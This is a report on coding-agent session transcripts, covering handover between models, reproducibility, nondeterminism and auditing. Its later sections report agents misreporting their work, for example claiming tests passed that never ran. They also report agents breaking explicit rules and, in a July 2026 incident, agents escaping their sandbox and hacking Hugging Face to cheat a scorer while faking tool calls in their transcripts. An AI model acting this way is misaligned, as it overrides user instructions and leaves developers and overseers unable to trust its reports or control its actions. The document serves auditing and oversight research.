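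Switching to the smaller model at the right point reduced accuracy only slightly. Kimi K3 alone solved 73.5% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. When Qwen took over 45% of the way through, the pair solved 72.6%, and the cost fell by 61.5% (Li and colleagues count Qwen as free). GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.1% alone and 67.3% when Qwen took over at 60%. Switching from Qwen to a larger model could give much worse results. When Kimi K3 took over from Qwen at 75%, they solved 37.2% with the history in the conversation and 50.4% with the log file.

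A model taking over a session may benefit from seeing the previous model's reasoning. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 reveal their reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't. In handovers to Qwen, putting the history in the conversation scored higher than using the log file by an average of 5.9 percentage points for Kimi K3 and 3.6 for GLM-5.3, but 0.7 points lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues suggest that the missing reasoning made GPT's history less useful. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because each average covers only four comparisons and the three models differ in many other ways.

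All four studies kept the harness the same. Nobody appears to have published success rates for sessions converted between commercial harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code, where the tools and system prompt change along with the model.

### The dispute over dependence

Developers disagree about how much these losses tie them to a provider. In the 2026 blog post *Coding agents have no moat*, a developer argues that there is no barrier to switching. They had moved most of their work from Claude Code to Codex after running into rate limits. They lost a few conveniences, such as starting a session from a phone, but changed little else, because users still own their code and data. They advise writing scripts and documents that a person could use, since a new agent can then use them too.

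Mozilla AI argues the opposite in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, saying that a written handoff can carry over a model's conclusions but the next model has to reconstruct the reasoning behind them. Mozilla AI also objects to memory features on the provider's servers, which developers can't easily search, edit or export, and to models trained for their maker's own harness. Like Zechner, it advises developers to keep the authoritative record themselves.

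Ronacher (2026) adds some examples in *Reflections on building cloud and local hybrid machine entities*, the slides for a joint talk. A provider may run a web search for the model without showing the user the results, so the user can't pass them to the next model. Some providers also no longer let developers write the opening words of a model's reply.

These critics have products to promote. Mozilla AI makes Otari, which manages a developer's access to different models. In its slides, Earendil complains of "a few walled platforms" and presents its own products, Pi, Radius and Lefos, as parts of an open alternative. Providers, meanwhile, benefit when customers find it hard to leave.

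The blogger and the critics are mostly talking about different things. The blogger changed agents and began new sessions, which is easy when the results are in the files. The critics are concerned with unfinished work and features that only one provider offers. The test by Ganz and colleagues partly supports the blogger, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79.7% of tasks from Luna's files alone, close to its own 83.7%. But a customer who leaves over a price rise may move to a cheaper model, and the cheaper models did noticeably worse without the transcript.

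The claim about harness-specific training has weaker evidence. Mozilla AI cites OpenAI's improved score on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI achieved it by keeping the model's reasoning and compacting its history, so it is evidence about hidden state, not harness-specific training. Ronacher's faulty edit calls are more relevant, but a single setting solved that problem.

Bargaining power is harder to measure. A customer who never switches providers can still benefit from being able to, because the provider has to consider that the customer might leave when it sets prices and limits. Hidden state weakens this bargaining power most for customers with long investigations in progress.

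### Shared formats

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), the most widely used shared standard in this area, defines the messages between an editor and a coding agent, but it does not move sessions between agents. People from the editor makers Zed and JetBrains help lead it. By November 2026 its stable version included commands to list, resume, close and delete sessions, though each agent still decides how to store them and for how long. An editor can therefore offer both Codex and Claude Code in the same window, but neither can open the other's sessions.

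ACP is in active use and still changing. Its maintainers published a first draft of version 2 on 20 July 2026, and the protocol's record of proposals lists working implementations of recent features in Zed and in adapters for Claude's agent and Codex. One new feature lets an agent report when it compacts a session and, optionally, share the summary. josevalim also suggests placing a small program between the editor and the agent to save the messages that pass through. This would give the user a readable history in the same format for every agent, but it would contain only what the agent sent.

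Cursor's *Agent Trace* is a narrower format that records whether a person, an AI or both wrote a given piece of code. A record can name the model and the commit and, according to Morph's *Agent Trace*, link to the conversation behind the code. The conversation stays where it was, so the link is useless once someone deletes the session. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams and placed the format in its "Assess" category. At least one outside programmer has implemented it, in the *agent-trace CLI* for Cursor and Claude Code.

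OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for details such as the model and the number of tokens used, so one monitoring system can read logs from many sources. These logs help a company monitor its agents, but they aren't meant for resuming a session. ACP's maintainers considered adding their own instructions for exporting such logs but dropped the idea in July 2026, partly because agents and editors can already use OpenTelemetry's standard settings.

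Two lesser-known projects come closer to a common transcript. The draft *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, February 2026) reduces a session to messages, tool use, reasoning and events, and keeps each harness's extra fields. Apache SkyWalking's *Session Data* converts records from different agents into one public format and keeps an exact copy of anything it can't interpret. An encrypted item kept this way is no use to a new provider, but the original provider may still be able to use it if the developer switches back.

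## What can be reproduced from a saved transcript?

Converters and shared formats help a second agent continue a session, whereas reproducing a session means starting over and getting the same result. How hard that is depends on what has to be the same. A person may only want to read what happened. A program can replay the recorded edits to rebuild the files, or re-run the recorded commands and compare their output. Getting a model to generate the same work again is the hardest.

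| Aim | In the date-parsing session | Needed beyond the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Read what happened | See that the agent changed the date format and ran the tests | The subagent's separate file, and a program that can read the format |
| Replay the edits | Turn the old `dates.py` into the repaired one | The starting commit, any uncommitted files, and the edit tool's rules for matching text |
| Re-run the commands | Get "6 passed" again | All of the above, plus dependency versions, the operating system and its settings, and any network responses |
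| Generate the work again | Get the same four replies from the model | All of the above, plus the system prompt, tool definitions, harness version, exact model and model settings |

A rerun that starts partway through a session also needs the hidden reasoning, which only the provider can read. Harnesses save some of the items in the last column, such as Claude Code's version number or Pi's system prompt, but the eight records of the date-parsing session contain none of them.

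### Two criteria for a reproducible session

A strict definition makes the second and third aims exact. A session is reproducible if it meets both of these criteria:

- **Edits:** replaying every file edit, starting from the commit before the session, recreates exactly the files that the developer committed afterward.
- **Commands:** running every shell command again, unchanged and in the same folder, gives output identical to the recorded output, byte for byte.

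The standard comes from reproducible builds, a practice in which anyone can compile a program's source code and get exactly the file that its maker distributes. Outsiders can then detect tampering. Similarly, if a session passes the first criterion, its recorded edits account for the committed code. Passing doesn't prove that an agent made those edits, because a person could write a matching transcript by hand.

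Ana's session meets the first criterion if she committed `dates.py` just before the session and again just after it. Replaying record 4 then changes `%m/%d/%Y` to `%d/%m/%Y` and recreates the repaired file. If she had uncommitted changes in `dates.py` when the session began, the starting commit holds a different version from the one the agent edited. If she tidied the code by hand before the final commit, the replayed file won't match the committed one.

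The second criterion is harder to meet. The worked example shortens the test result to "6 passed", but pytest normally also prints how long the tests took, so two successful runs rarely give identical output. Ana's session could fail this criterion just because the run times differ by a few hundredths of a second. She would learn more by comparing the number of passed tests.

Identical output can also be misleading. The unsafe database migration reports success even when it undoes its own changes. A program that re-runs commands should therefore work on a disposable copy of the project and its data. It also has to apply edits and run commands in their original order, because the tests in record 4 pass only after the edit.

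### How well replay works

Replaying a session's edits works well when the starting version of the code is known. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) replayed sessions in which GitHub's Copilot CLI had solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks. In 96.7% of the sessions, the replayed files matched the agent's final patch exactly. Each of these tasks starts from a known version of the code, which isn't always true of a developer's own session.

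Files that an agent writes with shell commands are harder to rebuild. An edit call contains the old and new text, while a shell command may run a script whose result depends on the machine. Goel and colleagues reconstructed some of these files by taking the finished version and undoing the later edits. That method needs the finished file, so the transcripts alone would probably have been enough for fewer than 96.7% of the sessions. On DeepSWE, the benchmark of longer jobs, a third of the patches contained at least one change that the researchers couldn't trace to a step.

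*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes two further problems. A replay program that searches for the exact old text may reject an edit that the agent's own tool, which matches text less strictly, accepted. The program also has to recognise commands such as `git checkout`, which can undo earlier edits. Shell commands matter because agents do most of their real work through the shell, according to SyFI TraceLab, which has published 665,453 steps from Claude and Codex agents.

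Re-running commands requires the original files and environment, which a transcript shows only in part. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, tried to rebuild both from the sessions of real users, starting with 20,000 anonymised records from June and July 2026. Their method has four steps:

1. Agents restore the files whose contents appear in the transcript, and fill gaps by inference or from public sources.
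2. They install the software that the recorded commands seem to need.
3. A program replays the recorded tool calls in order, and another agent scores each result from 0 to 1 for agreement with the original.
4. The agents repair whatever caused low scores, and the replay starts again.

The mean score was 0.9175, and human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces. The scores are an agent's judgements of similarity, so the mean is not the share of commands with byte-identical output.

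In Ana's case, the method could restore `dates.py`, because record 3 shows its contents. Only the subagent opened `invoice.py` and `report.py`, so their contents aren't in the main transcript. Recovery agents would have to invent plausible versions of these two files, and the date formats in them could differ from the originals without changing the result of any recorded command.

### Why a model may not repeat itself

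Even with the original files and environment, a model may reply differently. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the provider's software normally picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the reply repeatable.

Developers are losing access to the temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Google deprecated the setting for Gemini in July. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support it, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a value but ignores it.

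Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies, because computers round numbers as they calculate. A sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies server batching as the main reason the order changes. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how its processors divide up and add the numbers. Ana's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward builds on the changed text.

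Thinking Machines Lab sent an open Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical from start to finish. The changed software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a speed test with a smaller model.

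Rounding differences can come from hardware and prompt caching as well as batching. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of processors change the replies, especially in reasoning models, where an early difference can redirect a long chain of thought. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines prompt caching, sending requests one at a time to rule out batching between users. A reply based on cached numbers can still differ from one generated after the server reprocesses the whole prompt.

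Running the same tokens again therefore doesn't always rebuild the KV cache exactly, as Ronacher pointed out in 2025.

People who run a model on their own hardware can control more of what makes its output vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) cites work in which local models gave repeatable output once the researchers fixed the batch size, the decoding settings and the seed (the number that starts the random choices). Hosted services often added variation that users couldn't control.

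### Changed and retired models

Ana's rerun also needs the same model, and the model's name may not be enough to identify it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may put a new version behind an existing name without telling users.

Google has made such a substitution openly. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October it has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Ana reused the name Gemini 3.7 Flash from a September transcript, she would get a normal reply from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

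The tools can change as well. In September, Google replaced the version of its Antigravity agent that developers reach through the Gemini API. The old agent rewrote a whole file to edit it, while the new one replaces a range of lines. Given the same request, the new agent could produce the same code, but with different tool calls.

Eventually, providers withdraw a model altogether. The policies below were current in November or early December 2026.

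| Provider | Policy | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retired on 30 November |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice for generally available models and 3 months for specialised ones, including Codex variants. Previews may get as little as 2 weeks | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown due on 11 December |
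| Google, Gemini API | May send requests for a replaced model to its successor | Gemini 3.7 Flash: replaced 8 weeks after release |

OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety or legal reasons, but it sometimes gives more notice than it has to. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised model, is due to shut down on 1 April 2027 after six months' notice. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Cloud companies that resell models can set their own dates. Google Cloud blocks new access to a stable Gemini model one month before retiring it.

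A session that Ana recorded with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2026 can no longer be regenerated through Anthropic's own API, no matter what else she saved. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are studying. It has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that define a model, and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

### How much repeated runs differ

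Small differences accumulate over a long session. If each of n steps has an independent probability p of matching the original, the whole run matches with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps and p = 0.99, this gives

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the whole run would match about 37% of the time. The four model calls in the date-parsing session would all match about 96% of the time. For a 100-step run to match nine times out of ten, each step would need a probability of about 99.9%.

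Real steps aren't independent, because once one reply differs, the next call starts from a different prompt. The probabilities also vary from step to step. An agent will almost certainly open the file that a failing test points to, but it may be about equally likely to choose either of two reasonable fixes.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that the first difference between runs of the same task often came within the first few percent of the tokens, whereas it could come anywhere in the run if every step carried the same 1% risk. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three open models in two harnesses, running every task ten times in each configuration. Scores for a single configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its worst and best runs. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more stable.

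Individual tasks varied more than the overall scores. In one harness, Mistral's Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks per attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 76.2% of the tasks at least once and 49.1% every time, so results for about 27% of the tasks would differ between attempts. *WatchPoint* (2026) found a smaller effect in web development. It ran the same model twice at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run but failed in the other.

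Newer commercial models' average scores can vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), another web development benchmark, repeated its full evaluation three times. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But Ana has only one task, and an average over many tasks can hide changes in individual ones.

Two runs can also produce equally good code in different ways. The agent might open the test file before `dates.py` and describe its fix differently, yet make the same edit. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, ten times each to test which differences matter. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the details passed to them scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the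 time.

Success was significantly related to how consistent the order of tools was, but not to differences in the details. Where the order was most consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was least consistent. The tasks were short and the models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current coding agents. The results still suggest that an exact match is a poor test of a second run's quality, and that a missing or unexpected tool call deserves more attention than a reworded search.

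### What research software needs

Reproducibility matters more to researchers than to most developers because other people need to check their published results. *AI Sessions*, a catalogue of tools for archiving transcripts, argues that the sequence of prompts behind research code is "as important as the code itself".

A reader who has the code doesn't need the prompts to check a published result. A figure in a paper, for example, depends on the program that drew it, whoever or whatever wrote that program. If the code is missing, the prompts can't be relied on to produce the same code again.

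The reader needs to know the conditions under which the program ran. *A Dataset For Computational Reproducibility* (2025) requires the software dependencies, the steps to execute, the expected results and any necessary configuration. But when Blum and Schenkel examined code on GitHub for more than 200,000 scientific publications, they found dependency information in fewer than half of the repositories.

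If Ana's date parser were part of a study, she could publish:

- the exact commit, together with the input data;
- a lock file, which lists the version of every package the program uses;
- a container image, which holds the operating system files and installed programs;
- the command that produces the result, and the expected output;
- tests, including one that checks that 03/04/2026 means 3 April.

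Some tools collect much of this automatically. ReproZip tracks a command's requests to the operating system and packs the programs, files and dependencies the command used, so that another person can run it elsewhere. It can pack only on Linux, and it can't include websites that the command consults. But it records the environment while the command is running, which is more reliable than reconstructing it afterward, as Shi and colleagues had to try to do.

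Tests are valuable because they apply to any version of the code, including one that a different agent writes later, but they don't fully define a program. Goel and colleagues removed each block of code that an agent had added and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in a patch could be removed without causing a test to fail. Of those they examined further, 89% still affected the program's behavior. A rewritten parser could pass all six of Ana's tests but treat an empty date differently, so she should preserve the original code as well as the tests.

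When a reader wants to know whether a finding holds, new code can be better evidence than the original code, because rerunning the original also repeats its mistakes. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. With the three best agents, over 85% of the new coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and over 70% fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. When the results disagree, though, someone needs the original code to compare with the new code and find out why.

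A transcript becomes necessary when the agent's decisions are part of the research method. An agent may try several statistical models and keep one, or look through the data and decide which records to exclude. The final code may show only what the agent chose, while the transcript can also show the alternatives it tried. If a model labelled the data, the researcher should save the labels too, because the model may no longer be available when someone wants to check them.

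Studies of coding agents need transcripts from many runs, because one run can't show whether an improvement is real or due to chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran a single coding task 52 times for each pairing it tested. It cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 full runs of SWE-bench Verified, and a gain of 1 point about 36. Researchers who want others to be able to repeat such runs years later should choose a model with downloadable weights and archive the weights with the software that runs the model.

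## Do transcripts show what an agent did and why?

A transcript may be good evidence of what happened in a session even if it can't be used to regenerate that session. When a program breaks or data goes missing, people can use three kinds of evidence: the actions the harness recorded, the agent's account of its work, and independent traces such as system logs and the resulting files.

| Evidence | In the date-parsing session | What it can establish | Main weakness |
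|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | The tool calls and results in records 2 to 7 | What the model asked for and what it received back | Missing files, later edits |
| The agent's account | The final message in record 8, and any plan or reasoning summary | What the agent told the developer | The model may omit things or get them wrong |
| Independent traces | The changed `dates.py`, the operating system's log of programs started | That something happened, whatever the transcript contains | Seldom shows who asked for it or why |

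In record 8, the agent tells Ana that all 6 tests pass. Record 5 contains the pytest output that supports this. The agent also tells her that no other code needs changing, but the only support for that claim is the subagent's answer in record 7. She could check both claims by running the tests on another machine and searching the project for `parse_date`.

Evidence varies in how independent it is of the transcript. `dates.py` is on the same disk as the transcript, so an agent that can edit one can probably edit the other. A log on a server that the agent can't reach is stronger evidence.

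The agent's reasons are harder to establish than its actions. A transcript shows the request and much of what the model had read before it acted, which narrows the possible reasons. In record 3, the agent reads a format that puts the month first, which largely explains its edit. The model's stated reasons add less. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the reasoning text in Claude Code's transcripts is usually empty. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found reasoning text in only 11.5% of the sessions studied, with a median length of 40 characters. It also cites research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers, so even a longer explanation wouldn't establish why the agent acted.

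### One session in many files

Claude Code spreads a session over several places. If Ana's agent used subagents and a workflow (a script that coordinates several of them), the records would look roughly like this:

```text
~/.claude/projects/-home-ana-invoices/
  <session-id>.jsonl                                       main transcript
  <session-id>/subagents/agent-<id>.jsonl                  a subagent's steps
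  <session-id>/subagents/workflows/<run>/agent-<id>.jsonl  a workflow subagent's steps
  <session-id>/subagents/workflows/<run>/journal.jsonl     the workflow's journal
  <session-id>/workflows/wf_<run>.json                     the workflow's status
~/.claude/jobs/                                            state of background sessions
```

The second folder is easy to overlook because Claude Code creates it only when a session produces something that doesn't belong in the main file, as Pearce explains in *Inside the subagent trace file*. Anthropic's *Agent view* describes the last folder and recommends that programs get the state of background sessions from Claude Code instead of reading these files.

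Subagents now run in the background by default, according to Anthropic. In the main transcript, the immediate result of the call that started a subagent may therefore show only that the subagent has launched. The outcome arrives later, in a separate notification, so matching each call to its immediate result, as the worked example does, would miss it.

In one developer's Claude Code history, Apache SkyWalking found that a search of the `subagents` folders alone missed 96.3% of the subagent files. It found 107, while a search that included the workflow folders found 2,910. Workflow scripts can even end up in a different project folder from the rest of the session, because Claude Code files them under whatever folder the agent was working in at the time. Seven of 61 sessions were spread over more than one project folder for this reason, and one of them over six.

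Deletion had left further gaps on the same machine. Of 345 sessions in the prompt history, 330 no longer had a transcript. In 12 of 41 session folders, the main transcript was gone but the subagents' files remained, so an auditor could see the subagents' work in detail but not the conversation that led to it. A developer can also unintentionally split the record of one piece of work, because the `/clear` command starts a new session file with no link to the previous one.

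These figures come from one heavy user of workflows, and other machines will differ. But they show that a count of missing actions is unreliable until someone has checked all the folders. In Codex, even a complete set of files may lack the encrypted instructions to subagents.

Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* describes the project's own viewer, which joins the scattered files into one timeline and labels each link as exact, ambiguous, strongly inferred, unresolved or in conflict with another record. If an identifier fits several candidates, the viewer keeps them all. An auditor working by hand could use similar labels, for example by marking "the subagent searched every folder" as inferred until they can confirm it in the subagent's file.

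### Logs on a provider's servers

When an agent runs on a provider's machines, the provider's log may be the only detailed record. Such logs are rarely public, but anyone can read those of GitHub's cloud agents for public repositories. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories between May 2025 and 29 September 2026. Nearly all of them came from GitHub's own Copilot agent.

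A log contains the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the tokens used at each step. Richards and colleagues linked the sessions to the pull requests (proposed code changes) that came out of them and to the accounts of the people involved. A pull request shows only the resulting change, while the log also shows whether the agent ran the tests and what it did when they failed. Their collection includes sessions that ended in an error or produced code nobody accepted, which would be missing if developers saved only successful work.

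The hosted logs have gaps too. GitHub often doesn't store the comment that triggered a session, or the project's instruction file, in the session's own record. The text may appear in the log, but Richards and colleagues warn that it can be hard to extract reliably. The model's name is missing for 25.3% of sessions. Their figures imply that about 11,000 sessions, just under 2%, have no log entries at all.

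GitHub runs each session on a fresh, temporary machine and keeps the log after the machine is gone. That should make the log harder for an agent to alter than a file in the developer's home folder, though outsiders have to trust GitHub to keep it unchanged.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Few developers read whole logs, and most read the agent's final message instead. In September 2026, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published a large comparison of those messages with the recorded actions. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions from developers who had installed a recording tool. It contains 355,942 tool calls from 205 repositories, and 82.9% of the sessions used Claude Code.

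To measure how much a report omits, they proceeded as follows:

1. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, listed the separate claims in the agent's final message.
2. If a claim named a file or command, a program matched it to the first recorded action involving that file or command.
3. The model tried to match the remaining claims, and in the end it decided 52.8% of all cases.
4. The omission rate was the share of actions that no claim matched:

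omission = 1 − (matched actions ÷ all actions).

Ana's main agent made four tool calls. Its final message refers to the edit and the test run but not to reading the file or using a subagent, so the omission rate is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Across 5,115 real sessions, the mean omission rate was 0.906, so on average the final message referred to about one action in eleven.

Much of the high omission rate comes from the length of the sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so "I updated all 12 test files" would count as covering one edit. A report with four claims about 59 actions therefore has an omission rate of at least 0.93, however carefully it is written.

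The second measure has the same problem. A model read only the report and listed the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich scored each list with F1, which rises when more of the listed actions are real and when the list includes more of the real ones. The mean was 0.202 and the median 0.143. A list of four actions, all correct, from a session of 59 actions would score 2×4/(4+59) ≈ 0.13. The model was also told not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken, although an experienced developer would guess many of them.

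Both measures thus mostly confirm that reports are short. This still matters to auditors and developers, because they can't use a sparse report as a warning that the work needs correction. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

#### Drift toward the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether agents report what they planned instead of what they did. They used Haiku to extract the planned steps from the agent's earlier messages, added any formal task lists, and compared the order of steps in the plan, the log and the agent's report. On average, agents dropped 27.7% of their planned steps. Dropping steps didn't predict whether a developer would later change the code, so departing from a plan isn't in itself a sign of bad work.

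Each report received a score between −1 and 1, which was positive when the report resembled the plan more than the log. The median score across 2,327 sessions was exactly 0, so reports in general weren't closer to the plan than to the log. But scores tended to be higher when the agent's actions departed further from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55), and most reports were closer to the plan in the sessions with the greatest departures.

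Part of that correlation follows from the definition. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so the number can't be positive. The definition doesn't explain the positive values. An agent may base its report on the plan because the plan is already a tidy list, and nothing in the data suggests an intent to deceive.

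#### The check that failed

Two parts of the study relied on a model's judgement, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked both by hand. The extraction of plans passed. In 50 passages, 138 of the 171 plan steps the model listed were in the text, and it missed no steps in 41 of the passages.

The other check tested whether the log supported a claim. The model's answers matched the human coding on 56% of 99 claims, little better than chance given how often each answered yes. The model judged 67% of the claims to be supported, compared with only 36% in the human coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The hand-coded sample can't provide an overall estimate instead, because it contained only claims that the simple matching rules couldn't resolve.

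Agents sometimes report actions that their logs don't show. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the server, but the last action in its log was a check of the local files. A claim with no matching action may still be true, since a subagent or an earlier session might have done the work, but reviewers can use these gaps to decide which claims to check.

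The study has other limits. All the sessions come from one recording tool. The comparison with plans excludes more than half of them because they lacked a usable plan or report. The model that read the sessions belongs to the same family as most of the agents in them.

### When developers object

A developer who notices a false claim often complains about it in the next message, which leaves evidence in the transcript. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for such complaints in May 2026. They count a case as "misalignment" only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it did. Of these sessions, 5,785 come from SWE-chat, so this study and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's use some of the same data.

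OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed 29,896 cases, each with quotations from the session. A second pass by the model rejected nearly half, often because the developer hadn't actually complained, and 16,118 remained. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The model then classified every case by its form, its cause, the damage and how it was resolved. A case could have more than one form:

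| Form | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit rule | 38.33% | Marking a task as done without the approval the developer required |
| Misreading the request | 26.95% | Building endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | Claiming that an upload or test had succeeded |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | Causing a test or build to fail |
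| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | Blaming the cache for a fault in one file |
| Doing more than asked | 10.20% | Changing code when the developer wanted an explanation |
| Errors in running commands | 2.87% | Using the wrong path |

These are shares of the complaints, and a session can contain several complaints or none. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers complained less often per message they sent, but a growing share of their complaints concerned rule-breaking and misreporting, and a smaller share concerned coding errors. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting, because tests can measure working code more easily.

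In 90.50% of cases, the developer lost only time or trust. Eleven cases caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the loss of uncommitted work. These figures are approximate, because the model agreed with the experts on severity only 64% of the time. Most transcripts don't show how a case ended. In the 1,504 cases where they did, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%, and the developer had to object explicitly in 91.49%.

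The study is least conclusive about causes. In the largest category, at 36.49%, the agent received a clear instruction and didn't follow it, which describes the failure more than it explains it. In another 26.85%, the transcript didn't show a cause. The share with no visible cause was 48.17% for misreported work.

Searching transcripts for developers' complaints misses mistakes that developers fixed without comment or never noticed. The method is therefore better suited to showing what annoys developers than to counting how often agents make mistakes.

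### OpenAI's audit arrangement

An organisation can rely less on complaints if it collects several kinds of evidence as the work happens. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 8 May 2026) describes the company's own setup for Codex. As in the Codex cloud export, Codex sends prompts, approval decisions and tool results to a central log, and OpenAI has chosen to include the text of the prompts. The log also covers the use of connected outside tools and the network requests that the company's rules allowed or blocked.

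The second source is endpoint security software, which runs on employees' computers and watches for suspicious programs, file changes and connections. It can report that Codex did something unusual but not what the employee had asked for. When an alert arrives, an AI system looks up the original request and the surrounding events in the Codex log. It then gives the security team an assessment of whether the agent behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs investigation, and people review that assessment.

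If Ana worked there, the endpoint software might flag the command that rewrote the dates in her invoice database. Without that alert, the team might not have looked into it. The Codex log would show that she had asked for the change and whether anyone approved the command, so the team wouldn't have to ask her.

OpenAI writes that the logs help explain the "intent by the user and agent". The exported events are better evidence of the user's intent than of the agent's, because they include the user's words but not the model's hidden reasoning. The Codex events also come from the harness, so they are less independent of the agent than the endpoint alerts. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the AI system judges an alert correctly.

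### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

Two months later, OpenAI had to investigate a far more serious case. In July 2026, agents it was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These research runs lacked the safeguards of the commercial product.

Both companies learned of the break-in from monitoring data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company noticed it in its own security records and reconstructed what happened from more than 17,000 logged actions. On 16 July, Hugging Face could say what the intruder had done but not which model was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an alert about unusual account activity on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and find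 that its own agents were responsible.

The transcripts were most useful for explaining why the agents acted as they did. Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged without authorisation. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. They also wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. Nobody could have learned of that belief from Hugging Face's logs or from an ordinary developer's transcript, which lacks the full reasoning.

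The investigators also used the two sets of records to check how complete their transcripts were. They took 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had sent each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message channel. Most transcripts lacked some material, often because a container had been reset, and an unknown number ended early. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated the times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

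There was too much to read by hand, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They found these agents unreliable. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description. An agent's account can therefore mislead other agents as well as people, which is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's AI-assisted review of alerts.

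#### Altered records

METR found that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately faked, so that the transcript didn't match what the computer had done. All the examples it found were small tests and easy to spot. It found no successful large-scale falsification, but notes that a good enough one might be undetectable from the transcript.

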